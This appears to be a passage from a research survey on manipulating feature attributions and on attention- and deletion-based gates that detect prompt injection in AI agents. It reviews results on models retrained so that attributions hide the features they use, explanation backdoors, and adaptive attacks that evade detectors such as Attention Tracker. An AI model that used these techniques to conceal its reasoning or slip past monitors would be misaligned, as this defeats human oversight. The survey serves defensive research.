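Random noise alone disturbed the ranking of individual pixels. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed little because credit mostly moved to nearby pixels. A gate that adds up scores over a region would be more robust to this kind of noise, but it would not be protected against an attack that moves the centre of the map, the attack that produced the most visible changes.

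Ghorbani and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the number of features. They consider a simple model g(w·x), which applies a nonlinear function g to a weighted sum of the features. If an attacker shifts every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum changes by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 150,000 pixel values and equal weights scaled so that the weight vector has length 1, the absolute values add up to about 387, so shifting each pixel value by 0.01, which is too little to see, changes the weighted sum by 3.9.

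This simple model does not fully explain the attack. The shift multiplies all the gradients by the same factor, so the ranking of the features stays the same, and Tang and colleagues count such a rescaled explanation as stable. The shift also changes the prediction, as Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge. Deeper networks allow the attribution to change separately from the prediction. For 1,000 small images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the attribution fastest with the direction that changes the prediction fastest, and found that the two can be perpendicular. When they are, an attacker can move an image in the first direction without moving it in the second.

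Ghorbani and colleagues also point out that the attacked gradient is still correct, which matters for the meaning of premise 2. It accurately describes how the network would respond to a tiny change at the new input. In the ripple example, the slopes 1 and 0 are both correct for f at their respective points. The mistake is to read the slope as a measure of how much the feature contributes. Deletion attribution avoids this particular error. If "deleting" x₂ means setting it to 0, the output changes by at most 0.01, wherever x₂ is on the ripple. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x₂ the same tiny score.

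### Curvature and smoothing

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber et al., 2019) demonstrates a stronger version of manipulation A, in which the attacker chooses the new attribution in advance. In one example, a photograph of a dog was altered so that its heat map matched that of a cat photograph. In another, the heat map displayed a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated. The attack worked on six attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, with 100 photographs for each. The classifier's label never changed, and its full list of class probabilities typically moved by about 0.001. Results were comparable with three other networks and a second set of images.

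They explain this geometrically. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who wants to keep the output fixed has to move along the surface, so the gradient can turn only if the surface bends. In the ripple example, the surface is the curve x₁ = c − 0.01 sin(100x₂), which looks like a straight line from a distance. If x₂ rises from 0 to 0.0157 and x₁ falls by 0.01 to compensate, the output stays the same but the gradient turns by 45 degrees.

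Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound. If h is the gradient scaled to length 1, and p and q are two nearby inputs with the same output, then

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ λ · d(p, q)

where λ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood and d is the distance between the inputs measured along the surface. On a strongly folded surface this distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two almost identical images may have very different gradients. The bound also suggests a remedy, because a flatter surface leaves the attacker less room.

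Most image networks of the time used the function max(0, z), which has a sharp corner at zero. Dombrowski and colleagues computed attributions on a copy of the network in which a rounded function replaces it:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

A smaller β gives a rounder corner, and the bound on manipulation shrinks in proportion to β. With β around 1, the original heat maps reappeared under the manipulated ones. A related method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. In the ripple example, averaging the gradient over values within 0.1 of x₂ reduces its size from as much as 1 to at most 0.054, much closer to the real importance of x₂.

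Smoothing reduces manipulation A but does not remove it, because attackers who know about the smoothing can target the smoothed attribution instead. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this adaptive attack was considerably less effective than the attack on unsmoothed maps, though it still partly worked. On small pictures of clothing, Tang and colleagues could still lower the rank correlation between the attributions before and after an attack to 0.54, even in networks with rounded functions throughout. In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) used the median over noisy copies instead of the average, and report that it helps against both A and B.

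### Changing the output and keeping the attribution

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested manipulation B directly. Some researchers had hoped to catch adversarial images by their attributions, because an ordinary attack on a classifier often produces a strange heat map. The paper's attack, ADV², is designed to produce both a class and a heat map chosen by the attacker. It assumes full knowledge of the classifier and the attribution method.

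They took 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, and attacked four attribution methods that work in different ways:

- GRAD uses the plain gradient.
- CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, reads the map from the network's last feature maps.
- RTS is a separate network trained to predict the map.
- MASK searches for a small region whose replacement by noise makes the predicted class much less likely.

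The classifier output the attacker's class in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the combination of network and method, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. An ordinary attack, which ignores the attribution, succeeded in 100% of cases, so controlling the attribution as well lowered the success rate by at most four percentage points.

To see whether the attributions looked normal, Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between each attacked image's map and the map of the clean image, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ResNet-50 the average distances were:

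| Attribution method | Ordinary attack | ADV² built against this method | ADV² built against one of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.17 to 0.34 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.13 to 0.74 |

They also measured overlap, dividing the area highlighted in both maps by the area highlighted in either. For MASK on ResNet-50, the overlap was 0.65 with ADV² and 0.21 with the ordinary attack; for RTS, it was 0.93 and 0.29. The average overlap with ADV² was above 0.5 for every method, and above 0.62 on a model that classifies skin lesion images into seven diseases.

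These are averages over images, and Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of the attacked images would pass a detector with a fixed threshold. With an average overlap of 0.65, most images might pass a lenient gate but few might pass a strict one. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence about gates than any demonstration of A, because the attack produced both a wrong output and a normal-looking explanation.

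Zhang and colleagues suspected that the attack worked because a classifier and its attribution are only loosely connected. If so, an attacker should be able to choose the output and the map independently. To test this, they targeted a random class and a random patch of the image, and the attack still succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases. With CAM, the average distance of the resulting maps was 0.04 from the random patch and 0.50 from the clean image's map. The attack also worked when the target maps were copied from images of an unrelated class.

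The last column of the table shows that an attack built against one method was usually detectable under another, so a gate could compute two dissimilar attributions and check whether they disagree. This protection is incomplete, since attacks built against the other three methods all brought MASK's map somewhat closer to normal than the ordinary attack did. An attacker could also target several methods at once, which Zhang and colleagues raise as a possibility but do not test.

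Zhang and colleagues also tested feature squeezing, a defence that detects adversarial images by simplifying the image, for example by smoothing it, and checking whether the prediction changes. Smoothing caught about 99% of the ADV² images when the attack took no account of it. After they adapted the attack to evade it, smoothing caught 16.5% of the images built against MASK and 3.4% of those built against RTS, while the heat maps stayed almost as close to normal as before.

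Complete attribution methods constrain the attacker because completeness ties the scores to the output. If an attack raises the probability of the attacker's class from 0.01 to 0.99, the Integrated Gradients scores for that class must change by at least 0.98 in total. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this and describe it as a conflict between the attacker's two aims, but they warn that the constraint may be too loose to prevent the attack. Spread over 150,000 pixel values, a total change of 0.98 averages less than 0.00001 per value.

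With only five spans in an agent's input, the same total would be easy to notice. But completeness does not determine which span receives it, and the attacker would be satisfied if it went to the user's request. The bound also compares scores for the same output before and after the attack. A gate has only the scores for the action the agent finally proposed, with no clean version of the input for comparison.

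The attack's success against MASK is relevant to deletion attribution, which MASK resembles. The attack can succeed even when the influence MASK measures is real. An attacker who can alter every pixel can put the harmful changes on the dog, where a normal map is already bright, so that removing that region does weaken the attacker's class. An attacker who emails an agent cannot do the same, because the user's request is a separate span that the attacker cannot edit.

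### Models altered to hide what they use

An attacker who controls the model's weights can change the attributions for all inputs at once. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) gives the example of a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. The developer keeps the bias but retrains the model slightly so that its attributions no longer show it, then submits the model to a regulator.

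Heo and colleagues retrained three standard image classifiers with an objective that rewarded both correct labels and false heat maps. In one version, the maps had to highlight the frame of the picture regardless of its content. In another, they had to give low scores to the pixels that had been most important. On 10,000 new photographs, Grad-CAM maps met the researchers' criteria for successful deception 82% to 97% of the time in the frame version, and 96% to nearly 100% of the time in the version that suppressed the important pixels. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the network and the version.

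If the retrained network had started to use the frame, its new maps would be faithful. Heo and colleagues checked this on one retrained network by removing pixels in the order given by the original map. Confidence fell at almost the same rate in the original and retrained networks, so both relied on largely the same regions. Removing pixels in the order given by the new map had less effect than removing them at random, so the new map was unfaithful.

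Some combinations of network and attribution method resisted manipulation. Heo and colleagues tried to swap the attributions for "elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures containing both. On one network, the swap worked about 95% of the time with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. On another network, it worked no more than 4% of the time with either that method or Grad-CAM. Fooling SmoothGrad lowered accuracy by around 10 points, even when a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. Grad-CAM was easy to fool, even though it had passed the randomized-weight tests of Adebayo and colleagues.

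Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did the same to attention in text classifiers. They chose a set of words that the model was not supposed to use and added a penalty to its training:

total loss = ordinary loss − λ log(1 − attention on the forbidden words)

The penalty grows with the model's attention to these words, but it does not discourage the model from using them. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in a dataset where gender was a useful clue. Adding the penalty cut a recurrent network's attention to gender words from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. When Pruthi and colleagues removed the gender information from the data, accuracy was 93.3%, so the model trained with the penalty was probably still using it. The evidence is clearer in a task where pronouns alone determined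 the label. Attention to the pronouns fell from 96.8% to almost nothing while accuracy stayed at 100%, although a network without access to pronouns reached only 63.3%.

Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which a model can use a forbidden word while hardly attending to it. The first is to attend to the word's neighbours, which carry information about it because the network mixes information between words. When the researchers blocked this route, the network tended to use the second, which is to make the forbidden words' vectors larger. Attention multiplies each vector by a weight, so making a vector a thousand times longer offsets a weight a thousand times smaller.

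Hiding attention reduced accuracy in one task, where each film review came with an irrelevant sentence attached and the network had to hide its attention to the whole review. Attention to the review fell from 77.7% to 0.04%, and accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. Hiding attention to a few decisive words seems to be easier than hiding attention to most of a text, so an agent might be able to hide its attention to the account number in an email without losing as much accuracy.

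Wiegreffe and Pinter had made the attention weights as different as possible from the original ones, while Pruthi and colleagues moved attention away from particular words. The manipulated attention deceived participants in their study into believing that a biased model was not using gender.

### Queries that give the explainer away

Surrogate methods need no access to a model's internals. To explain one decision, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP also runs the model on altered inputs.

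Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, found a weakness in this procedure, and explained it again in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). The altered copies combine features in ways that real data does not. A person's record might become that of a 19-year-old with thirty previous convictions. A dishonest model can learn to recognise such queries and treat them differently:

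- if x looks like real data, it answers with the biased rule;
- otherwise, it answers with a harmless rule.

Slack and colleagues tried this attack on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States. Their biased rule used only race, and their harmless rule used invented features unrelated to race. A separate classifier decided whether each input was real or came from LIME. In every case, LIME's attribution shifted to the invented features, although the model's decisions about real people were identical to the biased rule's. *SHLIME*, a 2025 follow-up, proposes a defense.

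In Bhalla and colleagues' example, the painted sky caused a similar problem without an attacker. Slack and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit unnatural inputs deliberately. Deletion attribution on an agent also depends on edited inputs, such as a conversation with an email removed. If these edits are recognisable, a tampered model could behave honestly when a span is missing and dishonestly otherwise. Deletion scores measure the difference between the model's behaviour with and without the span, so the attacker could control them by choosing how the model responds to edited inputs.

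*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a general reason why altered models can produce false attributions. Real data occupies only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Almost all combinations of pixel values, for example, look like static rather than photographs. A theorem from geometry shows that one can extend a function defined on the real data to the whole space, with any choice of slopes in the directions that lead away from the data.

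Suppose that two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data, and compare the models

f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ + k(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in real data, and compare the models f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ + k(x₂ − x₁). They give the same prediction on every real input because x₂ − x₁ is zero, so no test of those predictions can tell them apart. The gradient of f is (1, 0), while that of g is (1 − k, k). Setting k to 1 moves all the attribution from x₁ to x₂, and setting it to 1,000 gives scores of −999 and 1,000. Real data determine only the sum of the two gradient components, because the two features always change together.

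### Backdoors that control the explanation

If a model's attributions are always false, a careful auditor may notice that they make no sense. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) describes an attack that uses a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. The model gives false attributions when the trigger is present, and otherwise its predictions and attributions are normal.

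The attack has three versions. In the first, the trigger changes only the attribution, which lets the attacker carry out manipulation A on any input they choose. In the second, called a red herring, the trigger changes the prediction and also directs the attribution to a harmless part of the input. In the third, called full disguise, it changes the prediction but keeps the attribution that the original model would have given. The last two are forms of manipulation B. The attacks worked on gradient, class-activation and relevance-propagation methods, and one model could respond to several triggers, each with a different false attribution.

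The useful version of the attack depends on what the defender expects to see. Against a classifier that detects Android malware, Noppel and colleagues used a red herring, so that the attribution pointed to ordinary features of the app. Full disguise would have been pointless there, because the classifier would have labeled an app harmless while the attribution highlighted its malicious parts. For images, they report that full disguise can defeat detectors that use attributions to find backdoors. SentiNet was designed partly for this kind of detection.

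*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence that uses batch normalization, which rescales values inside a network with averages collected during training. Batch normalization is common in image networks, but current language models generally use other kinds of normalization, so the defence would need adapting for them.

### What each attacker could do to an agent's gate

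The attacks require different kinds of control:

| Attack | Manipulation | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues; Dombrowski and colleagues | A | Any part of the input |
| Zhang and colleagues | B | Any part of the input |
| Heo and colleagues; Pruthi and colleagues | False attributions on all inputs | The model's weights, through training |
| Slack and colleagues | False attributions on all inputs | The model that the auditor queries |
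| Noppel and colleagues | A or B, on a trigger | The model's weights, and the input when the trigger is needed |

An attacker who controls only text that the agent reads could attempt the attacks on inputs. An attacker who controls the weights or the training could carry out the rest, and would need access to an email or web page only to deliver a trigger. An attacker who controls the attribution software needs none of these techniques. Altering a proxy model is an intermediate case. Heo and colleagues had to preserve their classifier's accuracy to avoid suspicion, but a proxy never chooses the agent's actions, so an attacker could corrupt it more severely without changing the agent's work.

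None of the attacks on inputs in the table involved a language model, and there are reasons not to apply their success rates to one. An attacker can change a pixel in an image by a tiny amount, but an attacker writing an email has to replace whole tokens, each of which has a fixed vector, so the smallest step may be much larger than the ripples that make manipulation A so easy. On the other hand, the changes to an email don't have to be small, because the attacker can add paragraphs of text that the user may never see.

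An attacker could also alter every part of an image. An email's author who attempts manipulation B against an agent can write only in the email, and must use it to raise the score of the user's request or lower the email's own score. Current language models process text in order, so an email that comes after the request cannot affect the vectors already stored for the request. It can still affect how much those vectors influence the next action, and attention and gradient scores depend on that influence.

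Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew every weight of both the classifier and the attribution method. The weights of a closed commercial model are secret, which makes the agent harder to attack. But when the defender computes scores on a public proxy, as RTBAS did with OPT-125m, the attacker can download the same proxy and study how it assigns scores. The injected text then has to make the agent carry out the transfer and make the proxy, a much weaker model, attribute the transfer to the user. Zhang and colleagues traced their success to the loose connection between a classifier and its attribution. The connection is even looser with a proxy, because the model that produces the scores does not make the decision.

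## Attention as a sign that an agent has been hijacked

An attention score can reveal a hijacked agent without being faithful, as long as it reliably changes during an attack. Two evaluations from October 2026 seem to disagree about Attention Tracker, the detector that Hung and colleagues built on this idea. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) found that it did little better than guessing on AgentDojo. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) found that it was the best of five detectors at telling successful attacks from harmless inputs.

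### How Attention Tracker works

Attention Tracker treats the model's input as an instruction followed by data. In the invoice example, the instruction is the user's request, and the data is the email or web page the agent has just read. Hung and colleagues measured the share of each head's attention that fell on the instruction just before the model wrote its first output token. In some heads, this share was high for ordinary inputs and much lower for inputs with an injection, because attention had moved to the injected text. Hung and colleagues call this shift the distraction effect, and it was stronger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

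Most heads do not show the effect clearly, so the method begins by choosing the ones that do. Hung and colleagues took 30 harmless sentences written by GPT-4 and made an attack version of each by adding a simple injected command. They kept a head if its attention to the instruction satisfied

mean(harmless) − 4 × SD(harmless) > mean(attack) + 4 × SD(attack)

where SD is the standard deviation. With the model Llama 3 8B, only 0.3% of the heads passed, or about three out of 1,024. On deepset, a public collection of injections, these few heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads together.

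For each chosen head, the detector then computes

focus = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

where A(I) is the head's total attention to the instruction and A(D) is its total attention to the data. The focus score is the average over the chosen heads, and the detector rejects the input if the score falls below a threshold. (The formula printed in Hung and colleagues' paper averages A(I) alone, but Kawasaki and Lee point out that the public code uses the ratio.)

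In the original tests, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 across two datasets and five open models. The models have 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2024, so they are small and old by current standards. The tests also used single prompts rather than agents carrying out tasks.

Even a perfect AUROC does not guarantee a good threshold. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested Attention Tracker on two benchmarks. The AUROC was 1.00 on both and there were no false alarms, but at its threshold the detector missed 69% of the attacks on the benchmark made from exam questions. This can happen if, for example, harmless inputs score between 0.8 and 0.9, attacks score between 0.4 and 0.7, and the detector flags only scores below 0.5. The AUROC is perfect because every attack scores lower than every harmless input, but attacks that score above 0.5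 still pass.

### Why long tool results look like attacks

Suppose an agent reads a short, harmless email. The chosen heads put 0.30 of their attention on the user's request and 0.20 on the email, and the rest goes to tokens that mark the format of the conversation. The focus score is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. The agent then opens a long, equally harmless list of transactions. The request receives 0.15 and the list 0.60, so the score is 0.15/0.75 = 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would reject the list as an attack. Lowering the threshold would not help if an injection in a short email scored 0.4, since any threshold low enough to accept the list would also accept the injection.

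Length alone can cause such a drop. If a head gives each instruction token r times as much attention as each data token, and there are n instruction tokens and m data tokens, then

focus = rn / (rn + m)

With r = 10 and a request of 20 tokens, the focus is 0.67 for 100 tokens of data and 0.09 for 2,000. Hung and colleagues tested on Llama 3 whether longer data lowers the score. It did, but so slowly that they concluded length hardly mattered.

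Kawasaki and Lee came to a different conclusion when they tested the method on agents. They scored the same five models just after each had received a tool result that might contain an injection. The tool results in AgentDojo were much longer than the deepset texts. On Llama 3, the focus scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo inputs largely overlapped, whereas on deepset the harmless inputs scored clearly higher. The AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.83 for Gemma 2 but only 0.39 to 0.59 for the other four models. A value below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate harmless inputs as more suspicious than attacks.

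Kawasaki and Lee also tried a trained classifier, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one a weight:

weight = (mean focus under attack − mean focus when harmless) / (sum of the two variances)

In practice they add a small correction to keep the weights stable. A head whose focus on the instruction falls during attacks gets a negative weight, and one whose focus rises gets a positive weight. Attention Tracker discards the heads whose focus rises. This has little effect on deepset, because almost all the useful heads there lose focus. On AgentDojo, 42% of the heads in Qwen2 1.5B focused more on the user's task when an injection was present. The AgentDojo sample was too small for Kawasaki and Lee to interpret individual heads, but this pattern suggests that length is not the only reason Attention Tracker fails there.

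The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models. "Synthetic" means the method learned from the made-up sentences, and "same" means it learned from other examples in the dataset being tested. LLMail-Inject contains attacks on an email assistant, and InjecAgent contains attacks delivered through an agent's tools.

| Dataset | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same | AttnDA, synthetic | AttnDA, same |
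|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Choosing new heads on AgentDojo barely helped Attention Tracker, but training AttnDA on AgentDojo raised its AUROC there to 0.94, so the attention weights do contain information about these attacks. When Kawasaki and Lee instead trained AttnDA on one of the other three datasets, its AUROC on AgentDojo was only 0.62 to 0.65. An operator would therefore need labelled attacks from the agent's own working environment, and could not be sure that the next attacker would use similar ones.

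The AgentDojo figures are also imprecise. Limited memory restricted Kawasaki and Lee to 51 samples from the banking and Slack environments, which they divided between training and testing. The 95% interval for the 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00. Efficient implementations of attention compute the weights but never store the full set, so reading them can take a lot of extra memory. For an input of 2,048 tokens, reading the weights raised peak memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. Kawasaki and Lee expect that storing only the last token's weights, which are all the detector needs, would reduce this.

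### Successful and unsuccessful attacks

Gupta and Tembey tested whether a detector responds differently to injections that the model follows and those it ignores. They used two models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls for each. Every input had one field for the trusted task and another for outside content, such as a support ticket to summarise. Language-model judges read each response and found that Qwen had materially followed the injected instructions in 800 cases and Gemma in 569.

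They compared Attention Tracker with four other detectors. One was PIShield, which trains a classifier on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. Another used the J-lens, a tool from Anthropic that translates internal states into words the model may be about to use, and looked for concepts such as "injection" and "fraud". The AUROCs for these three were:

| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, unsuccessful attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, unsuccessful attacks |
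|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five at detecting successful attacks on both models, but much worse at detecting unsuccessful ones. PIShield and the J-lens showed the opposite pattern. Gupta and Tembey attribute this to what each method measures. A model that obeys an injected command has to use information from the injected text, and attention carries that information to the token from which the model begins its answer. PIShield is trained to detect the presence of an injection, which may be easiest when the injection is so blatant that the model refuses it.

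The successful and unsuccessful attacks also differed in other ways. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey strengthened some failed attacks by adding similar text to each, then replaced the originals with the versions that worked. These versions account for 234 of the 569 successes (41%) on Gemma, so the detector may partly have responded to the added text. On Qwen they account for only 53 of 800, too few to explain the difference between 0.949 and 0.691. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that wording, length and type of attack could also have affected the scores.

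Gupta and Tembey's results differ less from Kawasaki and Lee's when both use the same definition of an attack. Kawasaki and Lee counted every injected input as an attack, whether or not the model followed it. By that definition, Attention Tracker's AUROC in Gupta and Tembey's study was 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma, close to the average of 0.72 that Kawasaki and Lee found on InjecAgent.

The average of 0.57 on AgentDojo is still lower than even the values of 0.691 and 0.636 for unsuccessful attacks alone, so a high share of failed attacks probably does not fully explain it. The inputs are a more likely reason. Gupta and Tembey's prompts were mostly short, and the boundary between task and outside content was always explicit. Harmless inputs of this kind probably have similar focus scores, so a shift of attention toward the injected text stands out. In AgentDojo, the scores for harmless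 inputs already vary with the length and structure of the tool results. The models were also different, and a sample of 51 is small enough that chance could have had a large effect.

Both findings can therefore be correct. Attention can move toward injected text when a model obeys it, even if a fixed threshold on that movement fails in an agent's ordinary work. Scoring successful and unsuccessful attacks separately on long tool results would test this explanation, but neither study did this.

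### Injection present, recognised and obeyed

These results make it necessary to distinguish three things that people call detecting an injection:

- An injection is present if the input contains text meant to redirect the model.
- The model recognises it if its internal state represents the text as suspicious or as conflicting with the task.
- The model obeys it if its action follows the injected text.

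In the invoice example, the agent might recognise and ignore an injection in the thief's email and pay the contractor as the user asked. A gate that stops every action when an injection is present would block this correct payment. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, measured how common such cases can be. They gave Qwen3-8B a simple classification task and 500 inputs with injections. With the plainest version of the task instruction, the model resisted 322 of the injections, but Attention Tracker rejected all 322 of those inputs.

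Qin and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same attention ratio that Attention Tracker uses. One predicts whether an injection is present, and the other predicts whether the model will follow it. Their system rejects an input only if both scores are high. On the same 500 inputs, it rejected 12.4% of the injections that the model would not have followed, and attacks that got past it and succeeded made up 1.6% of the total.

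Across six models and four tasks, the presence classifier distinguished attacked inputs from clean ones perfectly. Its score predicted poorly whether an attack would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the classifier trained to predict obedience. The two classifiers relied on largely different attention heads. On Qwen3-8B, detecting an injection required about ten heads, while predicting obedience typically required 100 to 300.

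Attention Tracker also detected injections perfectly in these tests, including those that failed, whereas Gupta and Tembey found it weak at detecting failed attacks. The results may differ because Qin and colleagues built most of their attacks from a few standard templates. Depending on the heads and the data, a low focus score may indicate that an injection is present, that the model is about to follow it, or only that the tool result is long.

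A model that recognises an injection may still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on 634 agent turns that contained an injection and that a classifier of the model's internal states had flagged. In 47% of these turns, the model recognised the risk explicitly in its output but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B the role of a company's customer-service assistant and attacked it with commands to abandon that role. When the model was obeying an attack, they replaced its internal state at one layer with the average state from cases in which it had resisted, to test whether that layer could control the outcome. Replacing the state had little effect through layer 18, but at layer 24 of 36 it made the model resist in 92% of cases. A simple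 classifier, however, could tell attacks from harmless questions at every layer, even the first. An attack can therefore be detected long before the layers at which this intervention changes the response.

This result is less certain for agents. Wen and colleagues placed injections in retrieved documents on 300 topics. Replacing the state with the average from cases in that collection where the model resisted the injection worked no better than adding random noise of the same size. In a smaller trial, an average taken from direct attacks did work. They also report that changing the state at a single token does not control an agent that acts over many steps.

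### RTBAS's attention classifier

Attention Tracker produces one score for the whole input and does not identify the email responsible. RTBAS uses attention to determine which spans the next action depends on.

To estimate how much each input token matters, Zhong and colleagues pass the agent's input and its proposed action to a proxy model. The score of input token i for output token o is

score(i, o) ≈ Σ |a × ∂L/∂a|

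where a is the attention weight from o to i in one head, L is the proxy's error in predicting o, and the sum covers all heads and layers.

Zhong and colleagues first tried this with OPT-125m, a proxy with 125 million parameters, on 3,424 pairs of a tool call and a piece of input. They divided the highest score in each piece by the highest score anywhere in the input. Of the pieces that the call did not depend on, 74% to 86% scored below 0.2. But so did 14% of the pieces that GPT-4o's calls depended on and 44% of those that Claude's calls depended on, and a cutoff at 0.2 would have missed them.

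RTBAS uses a small trained network instead of a cutoff. For each span, the network receives the total, average and several percentiles of the scores. It processes the spans in order and outputs yes or no for each. Zhong and colleagues trained and tested it on 40 labelled AgentDojo cases, and its accuracy was 85% on the training data and 81% on the test data.

An accuracy of 81% is modest for a component that classifies each span separately. If errors were independent, the chance of classifying all five spans in the invoice example correctly would be 0.81⁵, or about 35%. The figure also combines two kinds of error, which are treating an irrelevant email as a source of the transfer and missing the email that supplied the account number. If most spans are irrelevant, a network that labels every span irrelevant could have high accuracy while finding no dependencies.

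The scores also come from the proxy, not from the agent that chose the transfer. If an account number appears in only one email, both models will probably rely on that email, but a very small proxy's scores may not reflect the agent's other reasons for the transfer. Zhong and colleagues used a larger proxy, Phi-3-Mini-128K, for the full AgentDojo evaluation.

### Attackers who know the detector

Most of the results so far come from attackers who were not trying to evade the detector. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some of their attacks, but only to make the models obey more often, and they did not use any detector's scores. Kawasaki and Lee used attacks from existing datasets and did not adapt any to Attention Tracker, although some of those in LLMail-Inject came from a competition in which participants adapted their attacks.

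*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* tests Attention Tracker against an attacker who knew the detector and adjusted the injected text to get past it while still making the model carry out the injected task. On one of two benchmarks, the detector missed 66% to 96% of these attacks, depending on how much of the text the attacker could change. On the other, it missed all of them. Every attack that got past the detector also made the model give the response the attacker wanted.

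This is manipulation B on a language model, and it worked even though it had to replace whole tokens. The test used only single prompts, one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and at most 75 examples.

Qin and colleagues gave attackers access to the scores of their two attention classifiers, again on one model and one task. When the attackers targeted the classifier that predicts obedience, the share of successful attacks that the system caught fell from 94.0% to 73.3% with one attack method. The system still caught every successful attack when they used another method, or when they targeted the presence classifier instead. Each condition had only 50 examples. Attention classifiers therefore don't always fail against an informed attacker, but the weakest result matters most, because an attacker can choose the method that works.

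Wen and colleagues trained a related detector that reads the model's internal state instead of its attention weights. It reads layer 24, where their interventions had the greatest effect. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of harmless inputs, it initially caught every attack. It caught only 48% of attacks when the attacker knew the detector, and the model still followed the attacker's instructions. The signal could therefore be manipulated even though it came from a layer that can control the outcome. Wen and colleagues consider the detector a supplement to other defences.

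*AttnTrace* (2025) describes a method that uses attention to find the texts responsible for an output, and reports that it remains effective against text designed to receive little attention. Its precision and recall in that test cover only attacks that succeeded, so they measure how well an investigator could find the cause of a known incident, not how often the method would stop an attack in progress or raise a false alarm. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind also tested an attention tracker. More broadly, it found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on a fixed set of attacks.

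None of these studies reports an attack adapted to attention scores on long AgentDojo tool results, where Attention Tracker already has trouble detecting ordinary attacks. Zhong and colleagues did not test RTBAS's attention classifier against such an attacker either. They assume the attacker cannot see the agent's internal state, but both of their proxies are public, so only the small network that interprets the scores would remain private.

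## Deleting or rewriting inputs to find what caused an action

Deletion attribution removes a span of the input and measures how far the log probability of the action falls. This tests whether the model would have acted differently without that span, whereas attention scores only show where the model takes information from.

A score of 0 means removing the span doesn't change how likely the action is. A score of 4.5 means removing it makes the action about 90 times less likely. A negative score means removing it makes the action more likely.

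CausalArmor builds a gate on these scores. AttriGuard uses a related test that rewrites the outside text instead of deleting it. Both achieved almost complete protection on AgentDojo in their developers' tests but did worse when another group reran them.

### How CausalArmor works

CausalArmor runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending, writing or executing something. Searching and reading go ahead unchecked. For a privileged action, the gate computes one deletion score for the user's request and one for each untrusted span, where a span is the result of one tool call. It flags a span if

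span's score > request's score − margin

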